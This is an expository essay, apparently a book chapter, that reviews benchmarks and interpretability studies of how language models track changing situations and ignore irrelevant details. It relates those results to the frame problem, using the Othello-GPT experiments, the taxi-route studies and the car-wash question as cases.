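An example from Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, shows which errors a model can make. Block b3 is on top of b7, b7 is on top of b6, and b6 is on the table. A robotic hand lifts b3. According to the rules, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. After the lift, the hand is holding b3, b7 has become clear, and b7 is still on b6. Since b7 is not on the table, it is also still not stable. A model can get this wrong in three ways:

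- A **persistence error** alters or drops a fact that the action left alone, for example by putting b7 on the table.
- A **missed effect** overlooks something the action directly changes, for example by leaving b3 on top of b7.
- A **missed ramification** overlooks an indirect effect, for example by treating b7 as still covered.

Only persistence errors correspond to the problem that McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. A program that ignores every action never makes a persistence error, so a low rate is impressive only if the model also gets the changes right.

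### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster built a test without the clues that gave away answers in the beaker test. Each of its 2,200 scenarios describes seven boxes with up to three objects each, followed by twelve random operations that put an object into a box, take one out or move one to another box. The model has to state what is in each box after each operation, and an answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster sorted the answers by how many operations had affected the box and by whether its contents now differed from the opening description. For comparison, they used a program that guesses up to three of the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

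Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. It was usually right about boxes whose final contents were the same as at the start and almost always wrong about the others. GPT-3 did much the same. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guessing program on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations on the same box, it was still right in more than 25 per cent of cases. If its errors were independent, that would mean getting each operation right about 82 per cent of the time.

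The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a great deal of program code, and GPT-3 mainly on ordinary text. Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the difference in their results, because writing correct code requires keeping track of the values of variables. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this by comparing open models with versions that had further training on code. The extra code clearly helped a DeepSeek model and the two larger Llama 2 models, but did little for the smallest Llama 2 or for Gemma. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, scored 64.9 per cent on boxes that at least one operation had affected.

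They also compared an early Llama model with a version that had extra training in arithmetic:

| Model | All boxes | Untouched boxes | Boxes touched at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| With arithmetic training | 27.6% | 89.3% | 5.9% |

The overall score hardly changed, but the share of wrong answers about untouched boxes rose from about 2 to about 11 per cent. These wrong answers can only be persistence errors or copying mistakes.

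Both Llama models did far better on untouched boxes than on touched ones. In a sense this reverses the original frame problem, where the hard part was handling what an action doesn't change. A language model can get an untouched box right by copying the opening description, much as a sleeping dog program leaves an old entry alone.

The scores for touched boxes are harder to interpret. Suppose box 2 already contained an apple when the book arrived. A model that answers "the book" has made a persistence error by omitting the apple, while a model that answers "the apple" has missed the effect of the move. The test marks both answers wrong, and the published accuracies don't separate them. They also group all untouched boxes together, regardless of how many operations affected other boxes. If a model gradually lost facts as it read about other things, its accuracy on untouched boxes should fall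 as the number of those operations grows, but these figures can't show whether it does.

### Stories, with people for comparison

Descriptions of seven numbered boxes read more like a computer program than a story, and the studies that used them did not measure how well people do. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, followed by a question about where one of the objects ended up. The stories ranged from one object in one place to four objects in four places, though the 48 people in the study saw only stories with up to three.

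People found this surprisingly hard. When they had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent on the simplest stories to 65.0 per cent on the most complex ones they read. The number of things to keep track of explained the fall better than how recently the story had mentioned the object. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models of about 70 billion parameters each, were close to perfect at every level of complexity.

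That is good evidence that these models can follow simple movements, but the comparison is not quite fair to people, who had at most 40 seconds to read the story and 15 seconds to answer. A model can attend to every word of the story while it answers. Kim and Schuster report that they had no trouble with seven boxes as long as they could reread the description. People's errors in the stories may therefore be mostly lapses of memory, and a model with the whole text in its context window needs to remember less.

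Drożdż and Heilbron also found that a model with only 410 million parameters matched people when scored on whether it gave the correct place a higher probability than an incorrect one. Kim and colleagues had found good tracking only in much larger models with a lot of training on code. The two findings are compatible, because choosing the right place for one object is easier than listing the exact contents of seven boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the apparent need for size and code training reflected the demands of the boxes task.

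A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that a model has lost track of an object. Training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their scores by up to 52 percentage points when they had to name the object's place, but didn't make them better at choosing between a correct and an incorrect place. The training had apparently taught them to produce answers that they could already select. As with the boxes, however, the main results don't separate errors about objects that stayed put from errors about objects that moved, because they are grouped by the complexity of the story and by which object the question is about.

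### One action, or nineteen

Researchers in automated planning describe problems in a formal language that specifies, for each action, which facts it makes true and which it makes false. A program can then work out the correct answer to a question about an action's result, and templates turn the question into English. TRAC, an early benchmark of this kind, appeared in 2023. According to Handa and colleagues, it had a single domain with no more than five objects, and its true-or-false questions covered at most three actions in a row. Sequences that short can't show much about how accuracy falls as the number of actions grows.

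Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, used 13 domains, including moving cars by ferry and doing chores in a simulated home. The most relevant of its seven tasks, progression, describes a state and one action, and asks what will be true afterwards. The correct answer follows from a short formula:

t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The set of facts t that hold after the action a is the set s that held before it, minus the facts that a makes false, plus those that it makes true. Any fact not listed as changed by the action carries over, so the formula expresses the sleeping dog strategy mathematically.

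Kokel and colleagues drew their questions from four groups of facts: those that stayed true, stayed false, became true, and became false. This largely removes the problem with the seven boxes. A program that ignored the action would be right about the facts that stayed the same and wrong about those that changed. If each group supplied the same number of questions, it would get half of the true-or-false questions right, no better than guessing.

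GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, correctly answered 94.6 per cent of the true-or-false questions on progression and 90.0 per cent of the multiple-choice ones. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 97.7 and 96.2 per cent, or three and five mistakes in 130 questions of each type. ACPBench's main tables pool the four groups of facts, although its design would allow separate scores, so we can't tell whether the remaining mistakes were persistence errors.

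Following a whole plan was harder. In ACPBench's validation task, a model has to decide whether a sequence of actions can be carried out and reaches a goal. On multiple-choice questions with four options, GPT-4o scored 53.9 per cent and o1-preview 63.1 per cent. Some mistakes may come from losing track of the situation, and others from overlooking a condition for an action or misreading the goal.

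Handa and colleagues varied the number of actions, asking questions after 1, 10 and 19 actions in eight planning domains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to open questions, where the model has to write out the answer in full. "Possible actions" includes questions about which actions are possible next and which step in a sequence is the first impossible one.

| Model | Question | 1 action | 10 actions | 19 actions |
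|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Properties of one object | 88.5 | 82.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | The whole state | 73.3 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | Effects of a further action | 82.5 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | Possible actions | 27.1 | 34.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of one object | 71.2 | 62.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The whole state | 64.4 | 60.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Effects of a further action | 67.5 | 65.2 | 46.8 |
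| Llama 3.1 70B | Possible actions | 33.3 | 40.9 | 29.8 |

Each of these figures has a standard error, a measure of chance variation, of about 4 to 8 points, so most of the small differences mean little. GPT-4o's fall from 88.5 to 67.4 per cent on the properties of one object is harder to attribute to chance. It loses about 1.5 per cent of its remaining correct answers with each of the 18 extra actions. If it had a 12 per cent chance of error at every action, its accuracy after 19 actions would be only about 10 per cent. So either most of its mistakes after a single action have a cause that doesn't recur with each action, or most later actions do no harm because they don't affect the object in question.

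Oddly, after 19 actions GPT-4o did better at describing the whole state than a single object, although a correct description of the whole state includes every object. Handa and colleagues attribute the lack of a drop to chance. Lenient marking may also have contributed. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers, and in one of their examples it missed that a long answer had left out a robot, although it marked the answer wrong for other reasons.

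### Facts that nothing mentions

Handa and colleagues also sorted their true-or-false questions by the kind of fact involved, which comes closer to isolating persistence. Some facts are static: no action in the domain can change them, as with whether a road connects two places. As the number of actions rose from 1 to 19, accuracy on static facts fell from 85.2 to 82.8 per cent for GPT-4o, from 80.0 to 67.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 72.7 to 60.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on facts that actions change directly rose for GPT-4o and barely changed for the Llama models.

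They suggest that models overlook static facts in long sequences because no action mentions them. These would be the clearest examples of persistence errors. All three models got worse, but with standard errors of 6 to 9 points, each drop could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4o's is close to zero. The score for directly changeable facts also includes facts that could have changed but didn't, so it doesn't measure only missed effects.

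There was a clearer pattern across the models on negative facts, with accuracy about 12 per cent lower on questions about what is *not* the case. This matters for persistence because most facts about a situation are negative, such as b7 not being on the table, on b2 or in the hand. Brachman and Levesque's count of frame axioms includes a factor of two to cover negative facts as well as positive ones.

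### Indirect effects

The spoon that moves with its cup is a ramification, and one version of the boxes test comes close to testing for this. Kim and Schuster added an operation that moves the contents of one box to another without naming them, so the model has to keep track of what was inside. GPT-3.5 still beat the guessing program, but its lead shrank quickly as the number of operations grew. T5, a smaller model trained on the task, made almost all of its remaining mistakes on operations of this kind.

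Handa and colleagues tested ramifications more systematically by rewriting their domains so that some facts depended on others, in chains up to four levels deep. In the blocks domain, one can paint a block only if it is stable and the hand is empty. A block counts as on display only if one could paint it and nothing is on top of it. Lifting a block can therefore change several facts that are not in the description of lifting. On open questions about these domains, GPT-4o got nothing right, even after a single action. o1-preview got 18.4 per cent right, or 7 answers out of 38.

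GPT-4o's score of zero understates its ability, because an answer had to include all the relevant properties. On true-or-false questions about the same domains, it scored 81 per cent after one action. It scored 57 per cent (12 out of 21) after 10 actions and again after 19, which is hardly better than guessing. o1-preview scored 86 per cent after one action, 79 per cent after 10 and 71 per cent after 19.

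In its open answers, GPT-4o often didn't mention ramifications, even though it had been given the rules. The first robot in Dennett's fable, R1, failed in the same way. o1-preview identified most of the ramifications, but it often left some out and had trouble with negative facts. Unlike a true-or-false question, an open question doesn't name the fact to check, so the model has to think of it. Part of the difficulty of ramifications is therefore a small case of the relevance version of the frame problem.

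### Which verdict the errors fit

If the frame problem had dissolved for language models, they should make no persistence errors. Larger models make almost none about untouched boxes, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a study of models' inner workings, offers a possible reason. It reports that models gather the relevant information from the text once they reach the question, rather than updating a picture of the world after each operation. Such a model has no stored record to keep up to date, but it still has to find the operations that affected the object and ignore the rest, and it can get this wrong. Handa and colleagues' questions about static facts come closest to testing how often this happens, but there were too few of them to tell.

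The claim that models have solved the persistence version is plausible for single actions, where o1-preview made only a handful of mistakes. It is much less plausible for long sequences, at least for the models of 2024. A model with GPT-4o's error rate would get through 500 actions without an error less than once in a thousand attempts. The models of 2026 that complete half of METR's 12-hour tasks must either make far fewer of these errors or correct them by rereading their files. The strongest models in *ActionReasoningBench*, *ACPBench* and Drożdż and Heilbron's study all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

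*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) still describes reasoning about actions as posing "significant challenges" for language models, citing TRAC, *ActionReasoningBench* and *ACPBench*. Its method has the model extract the actions from the text, apply them one at a time to work out the final state, and only then answer the question. In effect, this gives the model the explicit record of the world that a classical robot kept. If the method helps, that would suggest that language models still have to work to keep track of a situation, which fits poorly with the claim that they have dissolved the frame problem.

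Some of the evidence points towards masking. Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o omitted the ramifications they had added because it had seen the original planning domains in its training data and relied on the effects it remembered. One would expect this kind of error from borrowed relevance. But o1-preview may well have seen the same public domains, and it mentioned most of the new ramifications, so familiarity with the originals can't be the whole explanation.

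Other results count against masking. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects in their stories with made-up words, or with things that made no sense in the setting, the models did about equally well. The models can't have been guessing from where such objects usually are. But the stories still followed a familiar pattern of picking things up and putting them down. Kokel and colleagues also trained a small model on questions from eight of their 13 domains. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions about progression rose from 52.5 to 97.5 per cent in those domains, and from 50 to 80 per cent in the five it had never seen. The model had learned something general about how actions work, though it still did worse in new domains than in familiar ones.

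## Whether models hold an internal state of the situation

Suppose two people look after a club's money. One updates a running balance after every payment. The other puts the receipts in a box and adds them up when someone asks how much is left. Both give the right answer, so their answers don't show which method each uses.

A language model that correctly lists the contents of a box may have kept a representation of all seven boxes and updated it after each operation, or it may have worked out the contents of that one box from the text when asked. It may also have relied on a shortcut that usually works, such as naming whatever the text last mentioned alongside that box.

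Transformers are well suited to working out the current situation from the record of past events, because attention can reach any part of the text. In the transformers behind chatbots, later words never change the vectors already computed for earlier ones. The vectors for "the spoon is in the cupboard" therefore stay the same after the text says someone has taken the spoon away, and anything the model works out about the new situation has to go into the vectors of later tokens.

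If a model works from the text, Fodor's question about which beliefs to re-evaluate arises when the model is asked about the spoon, rather than when the action happens. The model then has to pick out everything in the story that bears on the spoon, including events that don't mention it, such as someone moving the cupboard.

### Probing and intervention

Researchers have two main ways to find out which method a model uses. The first is probing, in which they run the model on many texts, record its vectors at some layer, and label each vector with a fact about the situation, such as whether the chest is empty. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector, and test it on new texts. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information.

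A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A powerful probe might also work out part of the situation itself from traces of the text. Researchers therefore compare the probe with controls, such as a probe on an untrained model. They then intervene by changing the vector to encode a different fact and checking whether the model's output changes to match. In a common version called activation patching, they run the model on two texts that differ in one detail and copy some of the vectors from one run into the other.

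In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas applied both methods to BART and T5, two early language models. In one of their examples, a chest contains only a key. The sentence "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty without mentioning the chest, so a model that encodes the chest as empty has registered a ramification.

Researchers tested this with text adventure games, using a probe to read the state of the game from the internal vectors of two language models, BART and T5. The probe got every fact about an object, or a pair of objects, right in 95 per cent of cases for BART and 97 per cent for T5. Assuming that nothing had changed would have scored 74 per cent, and a control without any language model scored 82 per cent. When the probe had to get every fact about the whole situation right, it scored 49 per cent for BART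 and 54 per cent for T5, while no control that lacked the models' original training scored above 15 per cent. Editing the vectors also changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways.

These results are stronger than those from the same study's beaker test, where most of the cases were easy. But BART and T5 read a text in both directions before they write anything, so the vectors for an early word can reflect later events. The beaker probe read the vectors of the opening description, where today's chatbots can't store an updated situation.

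### A board that the transcript never describes

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used a simpler world, the board game Othello. A player places a disc and turns over any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs. A transcript lists only the square of each new disc, so it leaves out which discs were turned over. Each move also leaves most of the board unchanged.

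Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict the next move from transcripts of 20 million random games, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Another version was trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so the model can't just have memorised transcripts.

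Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, got at least one square in five wrong. A probe with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer of Othello-GPT, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained copy. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe works with those labels, which makes it much less likely that the probe, rather than the model, was working out the state of the board.

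Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal vectors until their probe classified one disc as black instead of white. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, although the transcript was the same. Othello-GPT therefore has something like an internal board, and its predictions depend on it.

### Manhattan, with detours

A model can make legal moves without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

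"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test than checking whether a model's next moves are legal. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a model that tracks the situation should accept the same continuations after both. The paper applies the test to transformers trained on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model was trained on the shortest routes, and 97 per cent of the routes it produced for new journeys were the shortest possible. Nearly all its next turns were legal, and a probe could usually identify the intersection it had reached, but it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the stricter test. A model trained on random routes scored 0.50.

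Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes from the model trained on random walks. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors couldn't explain the result.

The researchers tested the models with detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. When they did this at 1 per cent of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent of turns it fell to 6 per cent. A detour changes the taxi's position but not the streets, so a driver with a map would only have to plan again from the new corner. This model had apparently learned routes without learning much of a map. The wandering model still completed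 51 per cent of its routes when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the wandering model's internal states and reached a different conclusion. A probe reliably identified almost every intersection. When they changed the model's encoded position to another corner near the destination, its next move was usually correct for the new corner. The model also kept a running record of its position. Erasing its record of recent positions made it lose track of where it was, but erasing its record of past moves did not.

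One explanation for the illegal turns is that the model has an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. The model packs thousands of intersections into relatively few dimensions, so their representations overlap. When a ride has already been long but the destination is still far away, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current corner weakens, and the signal for a wrong corner can exceed it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success in the detour test from 63 to 72 per cent.

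That is convincing for the model trained on random wandering, although its remaining failures show the repair was only partial. It doesn't hold for the model trained on shortest routes, where the same kind of probe worked reliably for only 13 per cent of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' Othello results followed the same pattern. A model trained on random games did well on their tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model recovers the structure of its world only to the extent that its training data require it. Ordinary writing is more like championship games than random ones, since people mostly describe situations that make sense.

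These were all small models trained on a single kind of sequence. Vafa and colleagues also gave general language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further statements after each set, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. It could find the right seating without having a stable representation of which seatings were still possible.

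### One model of the world or many local rules

Othello-GPT's internal board could also be less coherent than it looks. According to a summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that other researchers found its calculations looked more like a "bag of heuristics". One such heuristic might be to treat the disc on B4 as flipped whenever a player has just played A4 and played C4 earlier. This is often right, but it fails if the disc on C4 has changed colour since.

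The two descriptions are compatible. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the model has an internal board and also uses brittle heuristics, so the board explains only part of what it does. A collection of local rules can still handle persistence. Reiter's successor state axioms are local rules, and they work because each one is complete. Rules that only need to be right in typical games probably won't be complete.

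Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested for a coherent model by another route, reasoning that a model that has learned to track the Othello board should learn new facts about boards from few examples. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained Othello models on a small sample, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. The transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71, so the earlier training hadn't helped. The Othello models also tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves, a mistake that does no harm if the only task is to predict legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model alongside an accurate map, so the grouping alone doesn't show that a model lacks one.

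In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. To see whether the model had learned to rely on these, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In the correct law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance.

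The model did not need forces to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler also predicted them from the shape of an ellipse, decades before Isaac Newton explained why orbits have that shape. One can therefore track a planet accurately without knowing what would happen to it under new conditions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model received positions. The original experiment split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. They used continuous numbers instead and added noise during training to make the predictions stable. This model fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions. They report that the model came to represent forces when they restricted its attention to the most recent positions.

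This result bears on the difference between recomputing and updating. A transformer that sees a planet's whole history can fit a curve to the past positions and extend it. A transformer that sees only the last few positions has to work from the planet's current state, which in Newton's theory is all that matters for predicting its motion. Chatbots have long context windows, so they can rely on the whole history instead of tracking the current state.

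### How a transformer tracks shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task in which every event matters. A model reads a series of shuffles and has to work out the final order of the objects. For example, if three cups start in the order ABC, swapping the first two places, then the last two, and then repeating both swaps gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

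A faster method combines the swaps in pairs. Swapping the cups in the first two places and then those in the last two moves the front cup to the back. The four swaps are two such pairs, so the effects of both pairs can be worked out at the same time and then combined. Moving the front cup to the back twice turns ABC into CAB. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, and each further round doubles the number of swaps covered, so 100 swaps need only seven rounds.

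Li, Guo and Andreas trained small language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, then used probes and activation patching to see how the models tracked the objects' order. Some models combined neighbouring groups of shuffles over successive layers. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which narrows the possible orders. For three objects starting in the order ABC, an even number of swaps leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB out of six possible orders. These models then combined shuffles in a similar way to find the right order. Changing the order of the training data could change which method a model learned, and models that used the odd-or-even step generally did worse on longer sequences.

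No model simulated the shuffles one by one. A model using the first method gets the order after the hundredth shuffle without revising the order after the ninety-ninth. It has correct intermediate states, but it doesn't use each one to compute the next. (The method also represents each shuffle as a complete rearrangement, which includes the objects that stay put. That is cheap with five objects, but in a story with thousands of facts it would amount to a frame axiom for each of them.)

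Such methods have a theoretical limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of consecutive steps before it produces a token. For three cups, a shortcut takes the same number of steps however long the sequence is. For five or more objects, theoretical work by William Merrill and colleagues suggests that no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length, given an unproven but widely accepted assumption about which problems parallel computers can solve quickly. The limit applies to a single pass, and writing a chain of thought lifts it by giving the model more steps.

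In practice, large models may be far from this limit. If one layer could do one round, a thousand shuffles would need ten layers and a million would need 20, and large models have dozens of layers. Learning the method reliably is a more immediate difficulty. In Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments, accuracy was perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply.

Many everyday facts are also easier to track than shuffled cups. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) arranges tracking problems by how new values depend on old ones. In the easiest problems, nothing changes after the text has stated it. At the next level, an event can set a new value regardless of the old one. Painting a vase blue makes it blue, so a model can find the vase's colour by looking for the last time it was painted. Swapping two cups is harder because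 the result depends on where the cups already were. At the hardest level, the values can depend on one another without restriction.

### What language models do with ordinary sentences

Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether models use the same methods for situations described in everyday language. Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested this with the seven boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which found that models gather information when they reach the question. The evidence comes mainly from CodeLlama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, at the last word before its answer (the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the"). Probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Probes for which box held each mentioned object were right less than 30 per cent of the time. The model had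 worked out the contents of the box in question but apparently had no complete representation of the other six. It also showed no sign of going through the earlier states of the box in question in order from layer to layer.

The taxi model, by contrast, kept track of its position as it went. This is probably because a list of compass directions never names the current corner, while the story about the boxes names every object. Tang and colleagues suspect that when the names are in the text, a model has less need to keep updating its state.

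When the text leaves something open, a model that recomputes the situation for each question may settle that point differently from one question to the next. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes models that switch between two meanings of an ambiguous word during a conversation without detecting the inconsistency. Someone who kept updating a single picture of the situation would have to notice that it had changed.

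Tang and colleagues also discovered how the models handle removal. After "Remove the pill from Box 0", the model attaches something like a tag to the word "pill", which makes it less likely to name a pill in any answer, whichever box the question is about. In the original test this always worked, because no two boxes contained the same kind of object. The researchers therefore predicted new situations in which it should fail, and wrote 300 examples of each:

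| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and someone removes one of the pills | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |
| The text says to remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |

The figures are the rates at which the model wrongly left the object out. The last row is the weakest evidence, because a reader might assume the writer had named the wrong box. When the researchers disabled the tag in the cases with two pills, the model included the missing pill about three quarters of the time, which confirms that the tag was the main cause of the omissions.

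Current models may well make these mistakes less often, since the larger model did better in all three situations, and both models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without a chain of thought. But the two-pill case is a clear persistence error, because after a pill was taken out of one box, the models lost track of the pill still in the other. They made this error without having a stored picture of the boxes, so doing without stored beliefs is not enough to dissolve the persistence version of the frame problem.

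## Picking out what matters in a problem

Someone can know where everything is and still overlook what matters. Picking out what matters takes two abilities. Filtering means ignoring details in the problem that don't affect the answer. Finding means noticing a fact that affects the answer but isn't in the problem. A traveller who reads an email from her hotel can filter out the paragraph about the swimming pool, but the email doesn't mention that her passport has expired, so she has to think of that herself.

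Filtering out irrelevant information is easier to test than finding relevant information, because a tester only has to add a distracting sentence to a question with a known answer. Oka's route task also mostly tested filtering, whereas the relevance version of the frame problem is mainly about finding.

### Ignoring details that don't matter

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, producing 58,052 variations altogether. They called the test GSM-IC, for grade-school maths with irrelevant context. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She needs 8 more, whether or not the problem adds that her neighbour rides 7 kilometres to the bus station every day.

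Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95 per cent of the original problems after seeing one worked example, but only 72.4 per cent of those with an irrelevant sentence added. GPT-3.5's score fell from 80 to 68.4 per cent. Codex's score on the altered problems rose to 77.8 per cent when Shi and colleagues told it that it could ignore irrelevant information, and to 88.1 per cent when they took the most common of 20 answers. At least one of the 20 was right for 99.7 per cent of the problems, so the extra sentence rarely made a problem unsolvable for Codex.

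Codex solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This is the most alarming figure, but it is a strict measure because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that got each version right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve all 40 only 13 per cent of the time.

Codex was more accurate when the distracting sentence was on another subject, such as somebody's shoe size (80.7 per cent), than when it was on the problem's own subject (63.1 per cent). One would expect this from a model that selects information by similarity, because a distracting sentence on the same subject resembles the relevant ones.

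The errors also seem to reflect a sense of relevance borrowed from the training text. School problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number, and pupils may well learn the same habit. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, less accurate, but they didn't test people on GSM-IC. Some of the sentences in GSM-IC would make a careful reader hesitate. One gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, and the other ages in the problem then imply that he is only 14 years older than his daughter.

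*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used more tempting distractions. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

This test, GSM-NoOp, lowered the accuracy of every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tried. The drop was over 65 per cent for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and the reasoning model o1-preview also did markedly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models turn familiar phrases into familiar operations, for instance by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. They also showed the models eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra detail, which should have made it obvious that the detail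 was irrelevant. Several models did no better, but some that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved a lot, so examples can sometimes correct the fault.

A common objection to such tests is that people usually mention details for a reason. If Oliver were selling his kiwis to a shop that rejected small ones, subtracting the five small kiwis would make sense. The objection is weak here because the question asks only how many kiwis he has, which includes the small ones. But it does point to a difficulty in designing these tests: the more relevant an added detail looks, the better it tests filtering, but the more likely it is to matter under some sensible reading of the question. Human answers would show which items are ambiguous, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report none.

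*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this ambiguity by generating each problem from a graph that fixes which quantities the answer depends on. Distractions still made models choose wrong lines of reasoning and make arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractions helped, even on kinds of problems not covered in training, which suggests that models can learn to ignore irrelevant details as a general skill.

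Irrelevant text can also affect a model even when it isn't misleading. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant sentences, or even random words, slightly lowered the score that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the correct next word. The version with extra training in following instructions didn't show this drop.

Results for models from 2026 are better. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about everyday decisions, sometimes adding an irrelevant clause, such as that a couch has a light grey cover. The clause changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. This is a much easier test than GSM-NoOp, because the colour of a couch is obviously irrelevant, but it suggests that an irrelevant remark is no longer enough to mislead the better models.

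### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread widely online: if you want to get your car washed and the car wash is only 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces it to a Mastodon post by a user called Kévin. He had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four recommended walking. Commenters on the forum Hacker News soon connected the question with the frame problem.

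The connection is a good one, because the answer depends on the kind of fact that a frame axiom states. The car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and people assume that it starts at home with its owner, though the question doesn't say so. Walking moves the owner but leaves the car where it was. It also leaves countless other things unchanged, such as the car's colour and the position of the teapot, but none of them matters here. A model that recommends walking fails to account for the car staying at home, much as R1, the first robot in Dennett's fable, overlooked that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb along.

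Answering the question therefore takes very little knowledge or calculation. But the short distance is a strong distraction, because it would settle most questions about whether to walk or drive.

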